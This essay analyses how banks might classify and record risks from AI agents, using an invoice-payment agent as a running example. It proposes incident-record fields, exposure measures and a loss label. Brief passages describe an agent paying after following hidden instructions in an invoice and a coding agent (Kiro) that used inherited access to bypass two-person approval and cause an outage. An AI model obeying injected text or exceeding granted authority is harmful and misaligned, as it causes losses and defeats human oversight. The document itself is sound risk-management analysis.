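Agents probably don't need an eighth event type or their own capital requirement, but banks have good reason to make someone responsible for agents specifically. A risk category can be a heading in the loss data, a line in the capital formula, or a discipline with its own staff and methods, and a risk can have one of these without the others. For example, the blogger quintona points out in *Agent Risk Management* that the UK's PRA wants banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. Yet EU law counts model risk losses as operational, and the Basel capital rules give model risk no line beside credit, market and operational risk.

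People who write about agents hold five main positions, which differ mostly over the discipline. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Position | Who answers for the invoice agent | What that person examines first |
|---|---|---|
| Extend model risk | The model risk team | How often the agent misreads an invoice or takes a wrong step |
| Treat agents as operational risk | The accounts department, with the operational risk team checking its work | Payment limits, approvals and reconciliation |
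| Combine the two under one owner | One named manager who draws on both teams | Whether the two teams' tests cover the whole payment process |
| Create a separate framework | An AI risk team with its own rules | The agent's authority, tools, language model and supplier together |
| Use no category | Whoever already manages each risk the agent affects | Whether the agent makes that risk larger |

### Extending model risk

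According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, model risk management applies wherever an institution delegates an important decision to a model and must itself bear the consequences of the model's errors. By that test, model risk management suits the invoice agent even better than a loan pricing formula, because the bank delegates the payment as well as the estimate. Banks also already have validators, and building a new team would take years.

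The consultancy iason's *AI Agents and Risk Management* (2026) proposes "Agent Risk Management" as an extension of model risk management. Its own analysis gives some reason to doubt this approach. It sorts the risks into data, vendors, architecture and human factors, and describes how they shift from inside the model to operational and systemic risks as banks move from language models to agents and then to groups of agents. Szpruch and colleagues, who also want to extend model risk management, count skipped approvals and unsafe use of tools among agents' material failures. If model risk management covered such failures, validators would take on work that payment and security specialists know better.

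*Recursive Governance* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Banks keep lists of their models on the assumption that they know a model's inputs, calculations and outputs when they register it. An agent's behaviour also depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and some random variation, so the same instruction may lead to different actions.

Hemant Julka, founder of Certavixx Technologies, which has a commercial interest in AI assurance, agrees that an agent is more than a model but rejects part of this reasoning. Banks have long managed models that change with new data, come from vendors or give probabilistic answers. Julka thinks the important difference is that an agent has authority to act. This seems right. Validators can measure an unpredictable system that only drafts memos, but even a perfectly predictable one needs controls they don't usually design if it has access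 to a payment account.

Supervisors have also worried about applying model risk management too broadly. In a speech on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026), Bowman said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old model guidance over time, and asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* calls many of the core principles of model risk management a good starting point, even though the agencies have excluded agents from the guidance.

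### Treating agents as operational risk

The OCC put AI under operational risk before banks had agents. Greenfield (2022), then its deputy comptroller for operational risk policy, told a congressional committee that the job covered cybersecurity, payments and third-party risk, and that the same staff monitored AI. The Consumer Bankers Association likewise says banks have largely managed AI as an operational risk, using their frameworks for models and outside suppliers.

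The best argument for this position is that operational controls work whatever the cause of an error, so nobody has to classify the error first. If the invoice agent tries to pay €480,000 instead of €4,800, its €50,000 limit stops the payment whether the agent misread the amount, followed a fraudster's hidden instructions or was running on a faulty update.

A limit on each payment does not limit the number of mistakes. If the agent sends 500 wrong payments of €40,000, each within the limit, the bank has sent out €20 million. A daily cap would help, but to set a sensible one the bank needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and measuring that is a validator's job.

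### One owner for both

According to Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management*, some banks treat AI as a model risk for specialised teams, while others see it as an enterprise risk that senior leaders should oversee for the whole company. Several writers would combine the existing disciplines and make one person accountable for the result.

IBM says agents need no AI-specific regime, only a closer link between model risk and operational risk management inside the three lines of defence. Julka worries about fragmented ownership. The model team might test how the invoice agent reads invoices, the security team might control its passwords, and the procurement team might manage the contract with the language model's supplier. If a manager then lets the agent add new suppliers, all three reviews may still be accurate even though nobody has considered what the agent can now do.

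*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, suggests testing whether a bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. It recommends that every existing department, from procurement to internal audit, update its assumptions for machines that act without being asked.

Supporters of a single owner disagree about who it should be. Julka would name a business executive. Arthur, which sells AI monitoring software, thinks senior AI leadership increasingly has to own the work because it cuts across so many functions. An AI chief responsible for 300 agents could hardly know each one well. The head of accounts knows the invoices but may not be able to make the model team repeat a test. Whoever owns an agent needs the authority to switch it off.

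Naming an owner, as the American Banker article proposes, at least lets an examiner know whom to question, which is often unclear with a committee. But the article's own examples suggest that a named owner could be ineffective. Enron had a risk committee and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had quality controls, yet neither could challenge the business effectively.

Another difficulty with IBM's plan is that the three lines of defence may be hard to separate once AI is involved. Hsu asks who would be the first line and who the second when a bank uses an AI coding tool to rewrite its old programs. Developers who check the tool's code have some independence from it, but they still want the project to finish.

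IBM, Certavixx and Arthur all recommend more continuous monitoring or assurance, which each could profit from. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and Szpruch and his colleagues, two of them academics, also favour checks while an agent runs. But a vendor's claim that old methods fail needs evidence from someone else.

### Hsu's category error

Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, published on 18 September 2025, makes the fullest argument against forcing AI into one existing category. He describes two kinds of category error. A category can be so broad that it hides important differences, as the AAA rating did, or a set of categories can stop matching the market, as happened with deposits before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Both errors can be self-reinforcing, because people have an incentive to take more of whatever risk the categories miss.

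He then lists five properties that set generative AI apart from other bank technology:

- People can instruct it in ordinary language, which widens its uses and also the ways to misuse it.
- Its inner workings are very hard to interpret.
- It can behave in ways that nobody programmed, such as giving inconsistent answers or inventing facts.
- It can take actions through tools.
- Banks depend heavily on outside companies for it.

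ChatGPT, for example, has features of a model, software and a purchased service. Hsu therefore considers it a category error to force such a system into only one of those three frameworks, and thinks applying all three unchanged could be one too.

Hsu expects banks to take one of three approaches. Some will "shoehorn" AI into existing processes, perhaps with an oversight committee to connect the departments. Others will combine whichever existing frameworks each use of AI needs. An AI coding tool might need only the software and supplier frameworks, while a document search system that the bank builds itself might need only the model and software frameworks. A third group will write a new framework for AI that includes elements of the model, software and supplier frameworks.

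Hsu doesn't say which is best. He thinks banks differ too much for a single answer, so they and their supervisors should judge outcomes and revisit the choice often. People who want a separate framework can cite his account of the problem, but he leaves the solution open. He also thinks waiting may soon be the imprudent choice, so his argument doesn't support banks that avoid agents until supervisors decide.

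Hsu goes too far when he writes that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to AI models. Rabanser and colleagues found weaknesses in agents by rewording their tasks, which is close to the sensitivity analysis that validators have used for years.

### Do the analogies hold?

The AAA case partly applies to agents. Under the simpler approach in the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank needed €1.6 million of capital for €100 million of AAA debt (an 8% requirement applied to a 20% risk weight), whether the debt was company bonds or a slice of securitised mortgages. Banks and investors therefore had a strong reason to prefer whichever AAA asset paid most, and sellers had a reason to create more of it.

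Classifying an agent brings no such reward, because moving a loss between event types doesn't change the bank's capital. The label can reduce the bank's work, though. A US bank that calls a system "agentic" takes it outside the model risk guidance. If a bank had stricter rules for agents, Julka warns, a department could avoid them by calling its agent a "workflow tool" or "copilot". The incentive is weaker than it was with AAA ratings, and supervisors can counter it by asking what a system is allowed to do instead of what the bank calls it.

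Hidden dependence is a closer parallel. Many AAA mortgage securities looked like separate investments but depended on the same housing market, and five agents in five departments may depend on the same language model. In both cases, the categories focus attention on the individual item. But investors around the world relied on the AAA label instead of doing their own analysis, whereas a bank's internal label for its invoice agent influences few people outside the bank.

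The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that agents may not need a risk category of their own. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. It had reported the amount to regulators, but the usual categories did not make it prominent. Retail and wholesale deposits could both be uninsured, so supervisors needed to look for that feature across all the existing categories. The equivalent feature for agents would be delegated authority, which a trading agent and a refund agent both have. A bank could record that without creating a separate agent category.

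Hsu chose both examples with hindsight. He doesn't discuss categories that were roughly right and caused no trouble, so his examples show that a bad category can do great harm, but not how often a slightly imperfect one does.

### A separate framework

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes a governance framework specifically for AI in finance, because even AI systems that are not agents exceed the practical limits of existing frameworks. Quintona also argues for treating agent risk management as a separate subject.

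The strongest argument for a separate framework is that it would give banks and supervisors a clearer view of the agents in use. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), many institutions struggle to say which agents they have in production, what those agents may do and what controls limit them. Banks, vendors and regulators use different terms, and competing governance products add more. This makes it hard for a supervisor to compare banks or spot an outlier. For example, if one bank counts every chat assistant as an agent and reports 900, while another counts only systems that can act and reports 40, the totals don't show which bank takes more risk.

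A common definition would solve much of this, and supervisors could adopt one without creating a separate framework. A new framework would also have to define which systems it covers. Julka points out that SR 11-7 lasted 15 years because it rested on principles, while its successor defines its scope in the technology terms of 2026. Rules for "agents" could become outdated for the same reason. He would base controls on the authority a system has, so that they apply to a new technology when a bank lets it act.

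### Using no category at all

The OCC's instruction to examiners states the fifth position officially, but others held it earlier. American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI* reported in November 2024 that Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, doubted that regulating AI as a category made much sense for supervision. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that the existing federal framework was well placed to accommodate AI, though it also asked for clear and consistent expectations. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, asked supervisors to narrow the model guidance, use adaptive controls for agents and focus on outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Both associations represent companies that would have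 to comply with any new framework.

Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. Six weeks after he wrote, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for that purpose.

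The argument against a separate category for agents is that a bank cares about the harm a failure causes. A payment to a sanctioned company breaks the law whether a clerk or an agent sends it, and the compliance department already knows how to handle it. An AI risk team would have to learn sanctions law or call the compliance department.

Its weakness is that some risks are visible only across departments and banks. Michael Barr, also at the Federal Reserve, warned in the same month as Bowman's remarks that a handful of widely used and closely correlated AI models could lead to herding. He thought that combining them with fast markets and removing people from decisions could be "a real recipe for instability". Even so, if supervisors ask, a bank can report which models its agents use without having an AI category.

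### Supervising agents as staff

Hsu mentions treating agents like employees, with managers, permissions and personnel procedures, as a possible starting point. The comparison is attractive because banks already control people they cannot fully understand or predict, and whose thinking they do not validate. A bank gives a clerk a spending limit, a manager and access to certain systems, and takes these away when the clerk leaves.

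Some less obvious staff controls would also work for agents. US supervisors have long advised banks to make people in sensitive positions take two consecutive weeks away each year, because some frauds are discovered only when someone else does the work. A bank could send the invoice agent's work to clerks or to a different AI model for two weeks and compare the results. Hsu lists a version of this, running a second model in parallel, among good current practices.

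The comparison with human staff fails in several places. If ten clerks read a new refund policy separately and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding it, the chance that all ten misunderstand it is 0.01^10, or practically zero. If the bank replaces them with ten copies of one agent that has the same 1% chance of error, and the copies all read the policy in the same way, they will make the same mistake together, so the chance that all ten get it wrong is about 1%.

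A manager can't check enough of an agent's actions either. Eight clerks who each process 40 invoices a day make 320 decisions, and a manager who checks one in ten reads 32. At the same rate, the manager of an agent that takes 100,000 actions a day would have to read 10,000. Deloitte cautions that putting a person at every step could defeat the purpose of using agents.

Unlike an agent, an employee also has something to lose. A clerk who steals may lose a job or go to prison, and regulators can ban people from working in banking. An agent's past record is a weaker guide to its future behavior than a clerk's, because a new version of the language model may behave differently from the one that produced the record.

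Comparing agents with staff doesn't clearly show that agents need no category of their own. Staff are not a risk category, but internal fraud is an event type that depends on who did it, because banks learn different things from theft by insiders and theft by strangers. The closest equivalent for agents would be a way to mark losses in which the bank's own software chose the harmful action.

Responsibility must in any case stay with people. Hsu cites OpenAI researchers who argued in 2023 that some person or organisation should answer for any uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. An employee may share the blame for a mistake with the bank, but when the bank's agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank can hold only its own managers and perhaps a vendor responsible. Vendors commonly cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to the American Banker article.

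### Three precedents

Model risk grew into a full discipline after the 2008 financial crisis. The American Banker article blames part of the losses on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a panic, at banks where the models faced too little independent challenge. The OCC had already advised banks on validating models in 2000, so a lack of guidance cannot be the whole explanation. The main change SR 11-7 made in 2011 was organisational, giving reviewers the standing to oppose the people who built and used a model.

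The drawback was that the scope of model risk kept expanding, as Bowman's remark suggests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though supervisors had issued it as guidance. A new discipline for agents could similarly begin as advice about payment systems and grow to require paperwork for every chatbot.

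Supervisors took a different route with cyber risk, keeping it inside operational risk, as Greenfield's job description illustrates, but giving it specialist staff and its own reporting duties. Since 2022, US banks have had to tell their supervisor about serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Keeping cyber losses within operational risk avoided a separate capital charge and any argument over whether a stolen password is a cyber problem or a fraud problem. But banks could file similar attacks under different event types, which made totals hard to compare. ORX and the EU both later added a cyber label to fix this.

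The Basel Committee chose the lightest treatment for climate risk, with no new category. It concluded in a 2021 report that floods, storms and the shift to cleaner energy affect banks through the risks they already manage. A flood can make homeowners default, which is credit risk, and can also close a branch, which is operational risk. Banks could therefore use their existing tools and capital rules, and nobody had to decide whether a flooded borrower's default was a climate loss or a credit loss. But the loss data have no heading for total climate losses, and a supervisor can easily abandon a risk that has no category. US agencies withdrew their joint climate principles for large banks in October 2025, saying their general standards were enough.

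The risk from agents resembles cyber risk more than climate risk. A bank can list its agents, reduce their limits and find out afterwards which one acted, but it can't list next year's storms or switch them off. Climate risk is therefore a weak precedent for giving agents no label at all. Cyber risk is a better guide, although many agent failures, unlike cyber-attacks, would have nobody outside the bank to blame.

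### Duplicated controls and double counting

Critics of using existing categories mainly object to fragmented ownership, while critics of adding one mainly object to duplicated work. If a bank has 300 agents and a new AI risk team spends 25 hours a year reviewing each, the reviews would take 7,500 hours, or more than four full-time staff. Much of that work might repeat what the security and model teams have done. The extra work would be hardest on small banks. Hsu warns that practices at the largest banks could become the standard for community banks, which depend on vendors and have fewer people to do the checking.

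A single owner reduces the duplication if they read the existing reviews and order only the missing tests. For the invoice agent, that might be one test of the whole process after a change in permissions. This would cost less than a fourth review and address Julka's complaint, which is more about a gap between reviews than a shortage of them.

Making agent losses visible also conflicts with avoiding double counting, but only if agent losses form a separate total. In the earlier Canadian-style calculation, losing €10 million to a fraudster raised a bank's capital requirement by roughly €4.4 million. If the bank entered that loss under both external fraud and a new agent category, and the formula added the two, the requirement would rise by about €8.8 million. If the bank entered it only under the agent category, its fraud figures would be €10 million too low.

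A label avoids both mistakes, because the bank counts the €10 million once, under external fraud, and marks it as involving an agent. Anyone can then add up the marked losses without adding the total to the capital formula. Readers could still mistake the label for a cause, as they might with the Binance theft. The label also doesn't cover agents that have not yet lost money, so the bank would still need somebody to know which agents it has and what they are allowed to do.

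## What would a category designed for agents need?

A category for agent failures would need a list of the agents a bank runs and what each is allowed to do, as well as a log of what went wrong. Loss databases supply part of the log, but they contain little about an agent's authority, its model version or its effect on outsiders.

Researchers have begun to build such records from public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Kumar's employer sells agent-security products. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. Neither group focused on banks, but both ran into practical problems that a bank would share.

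### What counts as one event

Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They give an attack campaign one record, however many malicious files it involves. They give a software weakness and a later attack that exploits it separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

A bank needs a definite rule for counting events, and a workable one is to count all the harmful actions that a single narrow correction would have prevented as one event. If an agent misreads 400 invoices and overpays each by €90, that is one event if one change to its reading instructions would have prevented all the overpayments. Two unrelated misreadings are two events, because the only single change that would prevent both is replacing the language model, which isn't a narrow correction. The bank should also record the number of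 actions in each event, so that 40,000 mistaken refunds don't look like one large one.

The Basel rules already group a bank's losses by common cause, but they don't give each cause an identifier that could also appear in other records, such as those of a blocked payment, a validator's test result, or another bank's loss from the same faulty update.

### What should trigger a record

A bank should open a record when an agent causes a loss or when it breaches, or tries to breach, its delegated authority. Recording only losses would miss profitable breaches and blocked attempts, but if the bank recorded only breaches, it would miss ordinary mistakes made within an agent's limits, such as the invoice agent's €43,200 overpayment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), on payments between AI agents, points out that a correctly authorised transfer can still reach the wrong recipient.

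The record then has to separate actual harm from possible harm. Kumar and colleagues mark harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) meet that test. A bank that counted both kinds together could seem to have four times as many harmful failures as it had. If one cause leads to 200 blocked duplicate payments, the bank needs only one record with a count.

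A database needs a separate field for whether the agent itself acted. Kumar and colleagues distinguish these cases from those where the AI was the target, where a person acted on its output, and where somebody merely got it to produce a response. With this field, the database could include the Binance theft without attributing $6.34 billion to an agent's decisions. The field must allow for uncertainty, because the researchers marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

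Breaches are harder to define than losses, because software often permits more than anyone meant to allow. Wang and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval for changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A bank should therefore compare an agent's actions with the authority a person deliberately gave it, not with what the software allowed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) uses "autonomy creep" for authority that widens through defaults, remembered permissions or fewer prompts. To detect it, the bank has to record when somebody last approved each permission.

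### How much could go wrong

Five failures mean little without knowing how much the agent could have done. A simple measure of exposure is

E = n × v × (1 − r)

where n is the number of actions the agent can take before the bank would notice and stop it, v is the largest value of one action, and r is the share of the money the bank expects to recover.

Suppose the payment software caps the invoice agent at 40 payments a day of up to €50,000 each, staff reconcile the accounts every five working days, and the bank expects to recover half the money. Then n is 200 and E is €5 million. For the refund agent, 40,000 refunds of €12 with 90% recovered give an E of €48,000. Daily reconciliation would cut the invoice agent's exposure to €1 million without changing its payment limit. Without a cap, n would depend on how fast the software runs, and an agent's typical volume is a poor guide to how many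 payments it might make when it malfunctions.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes a score instead. It rates autonomy, reversibility, how far a failure can spread, and how quickly the system's decision rules change, each from 1 to 3, and takes a weighted average. An average of 2.5 or more would make extra controls mandatory. But low ratings offset high ones in an average. With equal weights, a highly autonomous agent whose actions nobody can reverse scores only 2.0 if the other two ratings are 1, even though these factors multiply when losses are measured in money. The score does account for change over time, which E leaves out. A model update can make failures more likely while every limit stays the same.

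### Causes and versions

The EBA's *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) leaves out the causes of loss events, on the grounds that event types, categories and attributes already let banks and supervisors identify the main ones. That doesn't hold for agents, because a clerk's double click and an agent's skipped check can be recorded identically.

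*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use in fields such as aviation. It divides causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had at the time) and cognitive errors (in observing, understanding, deciding or acting). The cognitive terms describe visible behaviour and don't assume a human-like mind. Because the three kinds of cause combine in a chain, a bank could record all of them for a single incident.

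| Cause | Duplicate payment | Payment after hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| System | The payment tool accepts an instruction without proof of a search for earlier payments | Nothing screens invoices for text addressed to the agent |
| Contextual | The invoice looks routine | A supplier has hidden a false statement in the invoice |
| Cognitive | Deciding: the agent skips the search | Understanding: the agent treats the supplier's statement as the bank's own record |

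Each row suggests a different repair, and the one for the system row is usually the most dependable. The cognitive row is the least certain because investigators infer it partly from the agent's written reasoning, which is not always reliable.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines failures from the perspective of the person who delegated the task. An agent can pass a technical test and still do the work in a way that person did not expect. For the invoice agent, that person is probably the head of accounts, who should therefore confirm the description of what went wrong.

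The record should also include the exact version of the model and of the system around it. Ezell and colleagues recommend this so that investigators can group incidents caused by the same system and try to reproduce them. For a rented model, the bank should also record the hosting service, the version of its own instructions and the time of the action, because the provider may update the model without notice.

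Suppliers may delete their logs before a bank discovers a loss. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, but the clerk in the earlier example didn't notice a March overpayment until November. The bank therefore has to keep its own copy of each run for at least as long as it might take to discover a loss.

### Oversight and harm to other people

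Wang and colleagues note that the two main public repositories of AI incidents do not record how autonomously the agent ran, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. These omissions matter most for fast agents. In 60 of their 695 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own. These figures cover incidents that became public and cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

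The bank would need to record more than whether a human approved the action, because an approver can stop paying attention. It could also record how many items the approver handled in the hour before the failure. A clerk who approved 300 payments in that hour had an average of 12 seconds for each.

The category would need a field for harm to others, separate from the loss total, that records both an amount and the number of people affected. Money alone is not enough, as one incident in the collection shows. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place.

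Most of this information is impossible to add years later. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool access for any of their 487 records, and for 390 they found no information in the sources on whether controls had worked. They also had too little information on authority, reversibility and financial loss to analyse them. A bank has all of this information on the day of the failure, so it should record it then.

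### Three designs

Operational risk specialists have not agreed whether AI is a single risk or an influence on many. Firms were split on this question in Risk.net's *Top 10 op risks* poll for 2026, which AI entered in fifth place. An eighth event type would suit the view that AI is a single risk, while an attribute would suit the view that it influences many. A Level 2 category falls between the two.

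| Test | New event type | New Level 2 category | New attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | Moves from type 7 to the new type 8 | Moves from 7.1 to a new 7.6 | Stays in 7.1, with an agent label |
| Payment after hidden instructions | Moves out of external fraud | Needs another new category under external fraud | Stays in 2.2, with an agent label |
| One class per event | Fails without a rule for ties, since both payments still fit their old types | Same problem inside each event type | Passes, because labels can overlap |
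| Consistent labelling | Depends on the tie rule | Depends on several tie rules | Banks can agree on the label while disagreeing on the type, but can also forget it |
| Ten years of data | Breaks the series that starts in 2016 | Leaves Level 1 intact, and Level 2 is new anyway | Leaves both levels intact |
| Cost | High, since it departs from the Basel list | Moderate | Low |

The one advantage of a new event type is that nobody could overlook it. But it would make the fraud figures too low, as in the earlier example of the €10 million loss.

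A single Level 2 category for agents would fail because agent failures fall under several event types. The EBA removed a category for cyber losses from its draft taxonomy for the same reason. The seven agent failures classified earlier fall under four event types, so agents would need at least four new categories. The EBA also merged most categories that held too small a share of events or losses, but it kept some for their strategic relevance or because it expected losses to grow. Agent categories could be included only on one of those two grounds.

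An attribute is the best of the three options. In the earlier example of ten banks with the same faulty update, it would have marked all ten losses, however each bank filed them. Any bank could apply it in all 26 categories, unless the drafters limited it to three, as they did the model risk attribute. ORX's *The power of a common language* offers some early support. It reports that in the first round of loss data under ORX's newer taxonomy, many material risks, such as third-party risk, became visible only through Level 2 categories and flags. The data were still partial, and ORX was judging its own design.

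The attribute alone would contain a single fact, so the cause, version and oversight fields belong in a separate form that staff fill in whenever the attribute applies. Cyber risk has a precedent for this too. ORX's *Setting the standards for reporting cyber events across the financial sector* (2026) gives subscribers an agreed format for cyber events in addition to the ordinary loss categories.

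#### How a label becomes official

Environmental risk is following the usual sequence for a new label. In 2023 the EBA recommended that banks identify whether environmental and social factors trigger operational losses. It then added a related attribute to its taxonomy, and it plans to add reporting requirements next. The taxonomy entered into force about 27 months after consultation began in June 2024. At that pace, a binding agent label would take effect in about April 2029 if consultation opened in January 2027. A single label might take less time than a whole taxonomy, and ORX or an individual bank could adopt one voluntarily at any time.

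The European Commission made attributes optional for older losses. An agent label could also be optional for them, and little history would be missing because few banks had agents before 2025.

The EBA called the cost of the taxonomy negligible, based on expert opinion rather than measurements. That seems about right for one more label. If a bank records 2,000 losses a year and staff need two minutes to decide on each, the label takes about 67 hours of work a year. Keeping the logs staff need to decide correctly is more expensive.

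### A sample record

This illustration shows an imaginary duplicate payment by a Frankfurt bank's invoice agent. The reference numbers are fictitious, and current rules do not include the agent label.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | L-2027-0388 |
| Shared cause number | C-118, agent skips the search for earlier payments |
| What happened | The agent paid a €30,000 bill for cleaning branches twice |
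| Trigger | Loss above €20,000, with no breach of payment limits |
| Dates | Payment on 12 March 2027, discovery on 2 April, accounting entry on 30 April |
| Number of harmful actions | 1 |
| Gross loss, recovery, net loss | €30,000, €0, €30,000 (the supplier is insolvent) |
| Event type and category | Execution, delivery and process management, 7.1 |
| Attributes | ICT (not cyber), third-party, retail, AI agent (proposed) |
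| Role of the AI | The agent acted |
| Agent and capability | Invoice agent A-017, payment capability, version 3.2 |
| Delegated authority | Up to €50,000 a payment and 40 payments a day, to approved suppliers only |
| Last approval of that authority | 14 January 2027, by the head of accounts |
| Exposure at the time | €5 million |
| System cause | The payment tool did not require proof of a search |
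| Contextual cause | The supplier sent the invoice again under a new file name |
| Cognitive error | Deciding |
| Model | Rented model, version and hosting service as logged, not confirmed by the supplier |
| Human oversight | No approval step, and 212 agent actions since a person last reviewed its work |
| Harm to others | None known |
| Related near misses | Two duplicates in February, worth €17,000, which clerks caught before payment |
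| Related validation finding | V-2026-041, search skipped in 6 of 1,000 test runs |
| Unknown | Whether the supplier changed the model between the test and the loss |
| Correction | The payment tool now refuses any payment without a search result |

A bank would submit only some of these fields to a supervisor. Without the row for unknown facts, a reader could take an empty field to mean that the bank had checked and found nothing.

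### Connecting the loss to the model inventory

Without the shared cause number, the validators at the bank in the example would know only that the agent skips the search in 0.6% of runs, which they might accept. The operations staff would know only that somebody paid a cleaning bill twice. Neither department would have a strong reason to contact the other.

The connection can start with the payment. The bank gives each agent a permanent inventory number and never reuses it, a rule Kumar and colleagues also follow. Each run of the agent also has a number, which the payment system stores with the payment, as it would a clerk's user name. When staff record a loss, they enter the payment reference. The database then finds the run, fills in the agent, version and limits, and applies the agent label without anyone having to know that an agent was involved.

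The run logs that Szpruch and colleagues propose would supply much of this, since they record the capability's identifier and version, the tools it could use, the authorisation decisions and any approvals. The database can then list every open validation finding for that capability. A person should confirm the match by replaying the run, because two failures of the same capability may have different causes. For example, the agent might run the search but miss the earlier payment because the supplier had altered the invoice number. Requiring a search would not prevent that duplicate payment.

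Once the two records share a number, each becomes a check on the other. Suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices a year and 2% of them are duplicates. If it skips the search in 0.6% of cases, and is no more likely to skip it for duplicates, the bank should expect

10,000 × 0.006 × 0.02 = 1.2 duplicate payments a year

One or two such losses would be consistent with the test. Ten would mean that the test was unrealistic, that the model had changed, or that duplicate invoices themselves lead the agent to skip the search. The comparison also helps other departments, because Szpruch and colleagues link each failure to a capability, and a repair then benefits every workflow that uses that capability.

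This works best for payments. Bad advice has no payment reference, so the bank would have to search by customer and conversation. If the customer sues three years later, the bank can still make the link only if it kept the conversation.

### What five events a year can tell a bank

Even a perfect record may contain few events. Suppose the bank labels five agent losses in a year. If losses occur independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k in a year is

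P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k ÷ k!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. A 95% interval for λ runs from the rate at which five or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Those rates are about 1.6 and 11.7. The data therefore fit a bank that normally has two agent losses a year and one that normally has eleven.

Now suppose the bank has ten losses the next year, up from five. If the true rate had not changed, a split of the 15 losses at least as uneven as ten and five would happen about 30% of the time. The bank should investigate each loss, but the increase alone is weak evidence that its agents got worse.

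Near misses provide more data. With 200 blocked duplicate payments, the 95% interval is about 173 to 230, which is narrow enough to detect a change of a third. Near misses predict losses only where the same cause produces both, which is another reason to use the shared cause number.

#### Pooling across banks

If 20 similar banks pool their losses and each has five, the total is 100, with an interval of about 81 to 122, or 4.1 to 6.1 per bank. The pooled data would show whether agent losses are rising across the industry and reveal kinds of failure that one bank might see once in ten years.

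Pooling is less useful to an individual bank. If the same 100 losses came from twenty banks, ten with one loss each and ten with nine, the average of five would describe none of them. Dividing each bank's losses by the number of actions its agents take would help, since a bank whose agents make ten times as many payments should expect more failures.

Shared suppliers are a worse problem. If one faulty update caused all five losses at each of the 20 banks, the pool holds 100 losses but only one independent cause, and the narrow interval is wrong. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, the ordinary 95% interval for the 24% share of realised harm is 20% to 29%, but it widens to 15% to 38% when they treat records from the same source as a block. Banks could make a similar adjustment by grouping losses by model version and cause number.

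Pooling also can't make up for missing labels. If half the banks never apply the label, the pooled rate will be about half the true rate, with an interval narrow enough to make the wrong rate look reliable. A pool of 100 mostly small losses doesn't show how large the worst loss could be either.

### Reasons to leave the label off

Leaving the label off does not reduce the capital a bank must hold, because the label does not change the loss total. Staff may have other reasons to avoid it. A department that depends on its agent may fear that a labelled loss will lead to a lower payment limit, and a manager who promised savings from automation may prefer "processing failure". Managers may also be tempted to overuse the label, because blaming the agent can excuse them for setting a careless limit.

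The breach trigger gives banks an incentive to set loose limits. A bank that lets its invoice agent pay up to €5 million will record fewer breaches than one that stops it at €50,000, although it is taking far more risk. Supervisors should never compare breach counts without the exposure figures beside them. A bank that logs every blocked attempt will also look worse than one that logs none. Kumar and colleagues encounter the same distortion in public data, where companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible and controls that worked seldom appear.

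Applying the label automatically from the payment reference removes most of the discretion. Internal audit can estimate by sampling how many agent-caused losses still lack the label. If auditors read 200 of 2,000 unlabelled losses and find that agents caused six, about 60 of the 2,000 probably should have the label. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be half or double that, but an estimate near 60 would be a serious finding at a bank that had labelled five.

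The label should depend on what the system did, so that a department cannot avoid the rule by renaming its agent. Kumar and colleagues judge autonomy this way, by how independently a system acted in the event and not by how it was marketed. Trained people can apply such definitions fairly consistently. In a study by Wang and colleagues, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and scored 0.95 for agreement on autonomy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they used only two levels of autonomy, and the team had revised its definitions of the failure types more than sixteen times. Bank staff who use the label a few times a year would need definitions at least as simple.

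Near misses need gentler treatment because nobody outside the department would notice if staff stopped reporting them. Aviation relies on voluntary reports to NASA, which warns that these reports cannot show how often incidents happen. Banks could accept the same limit for near misses that people report, and use the software's logs of blocked payments when they need a count.
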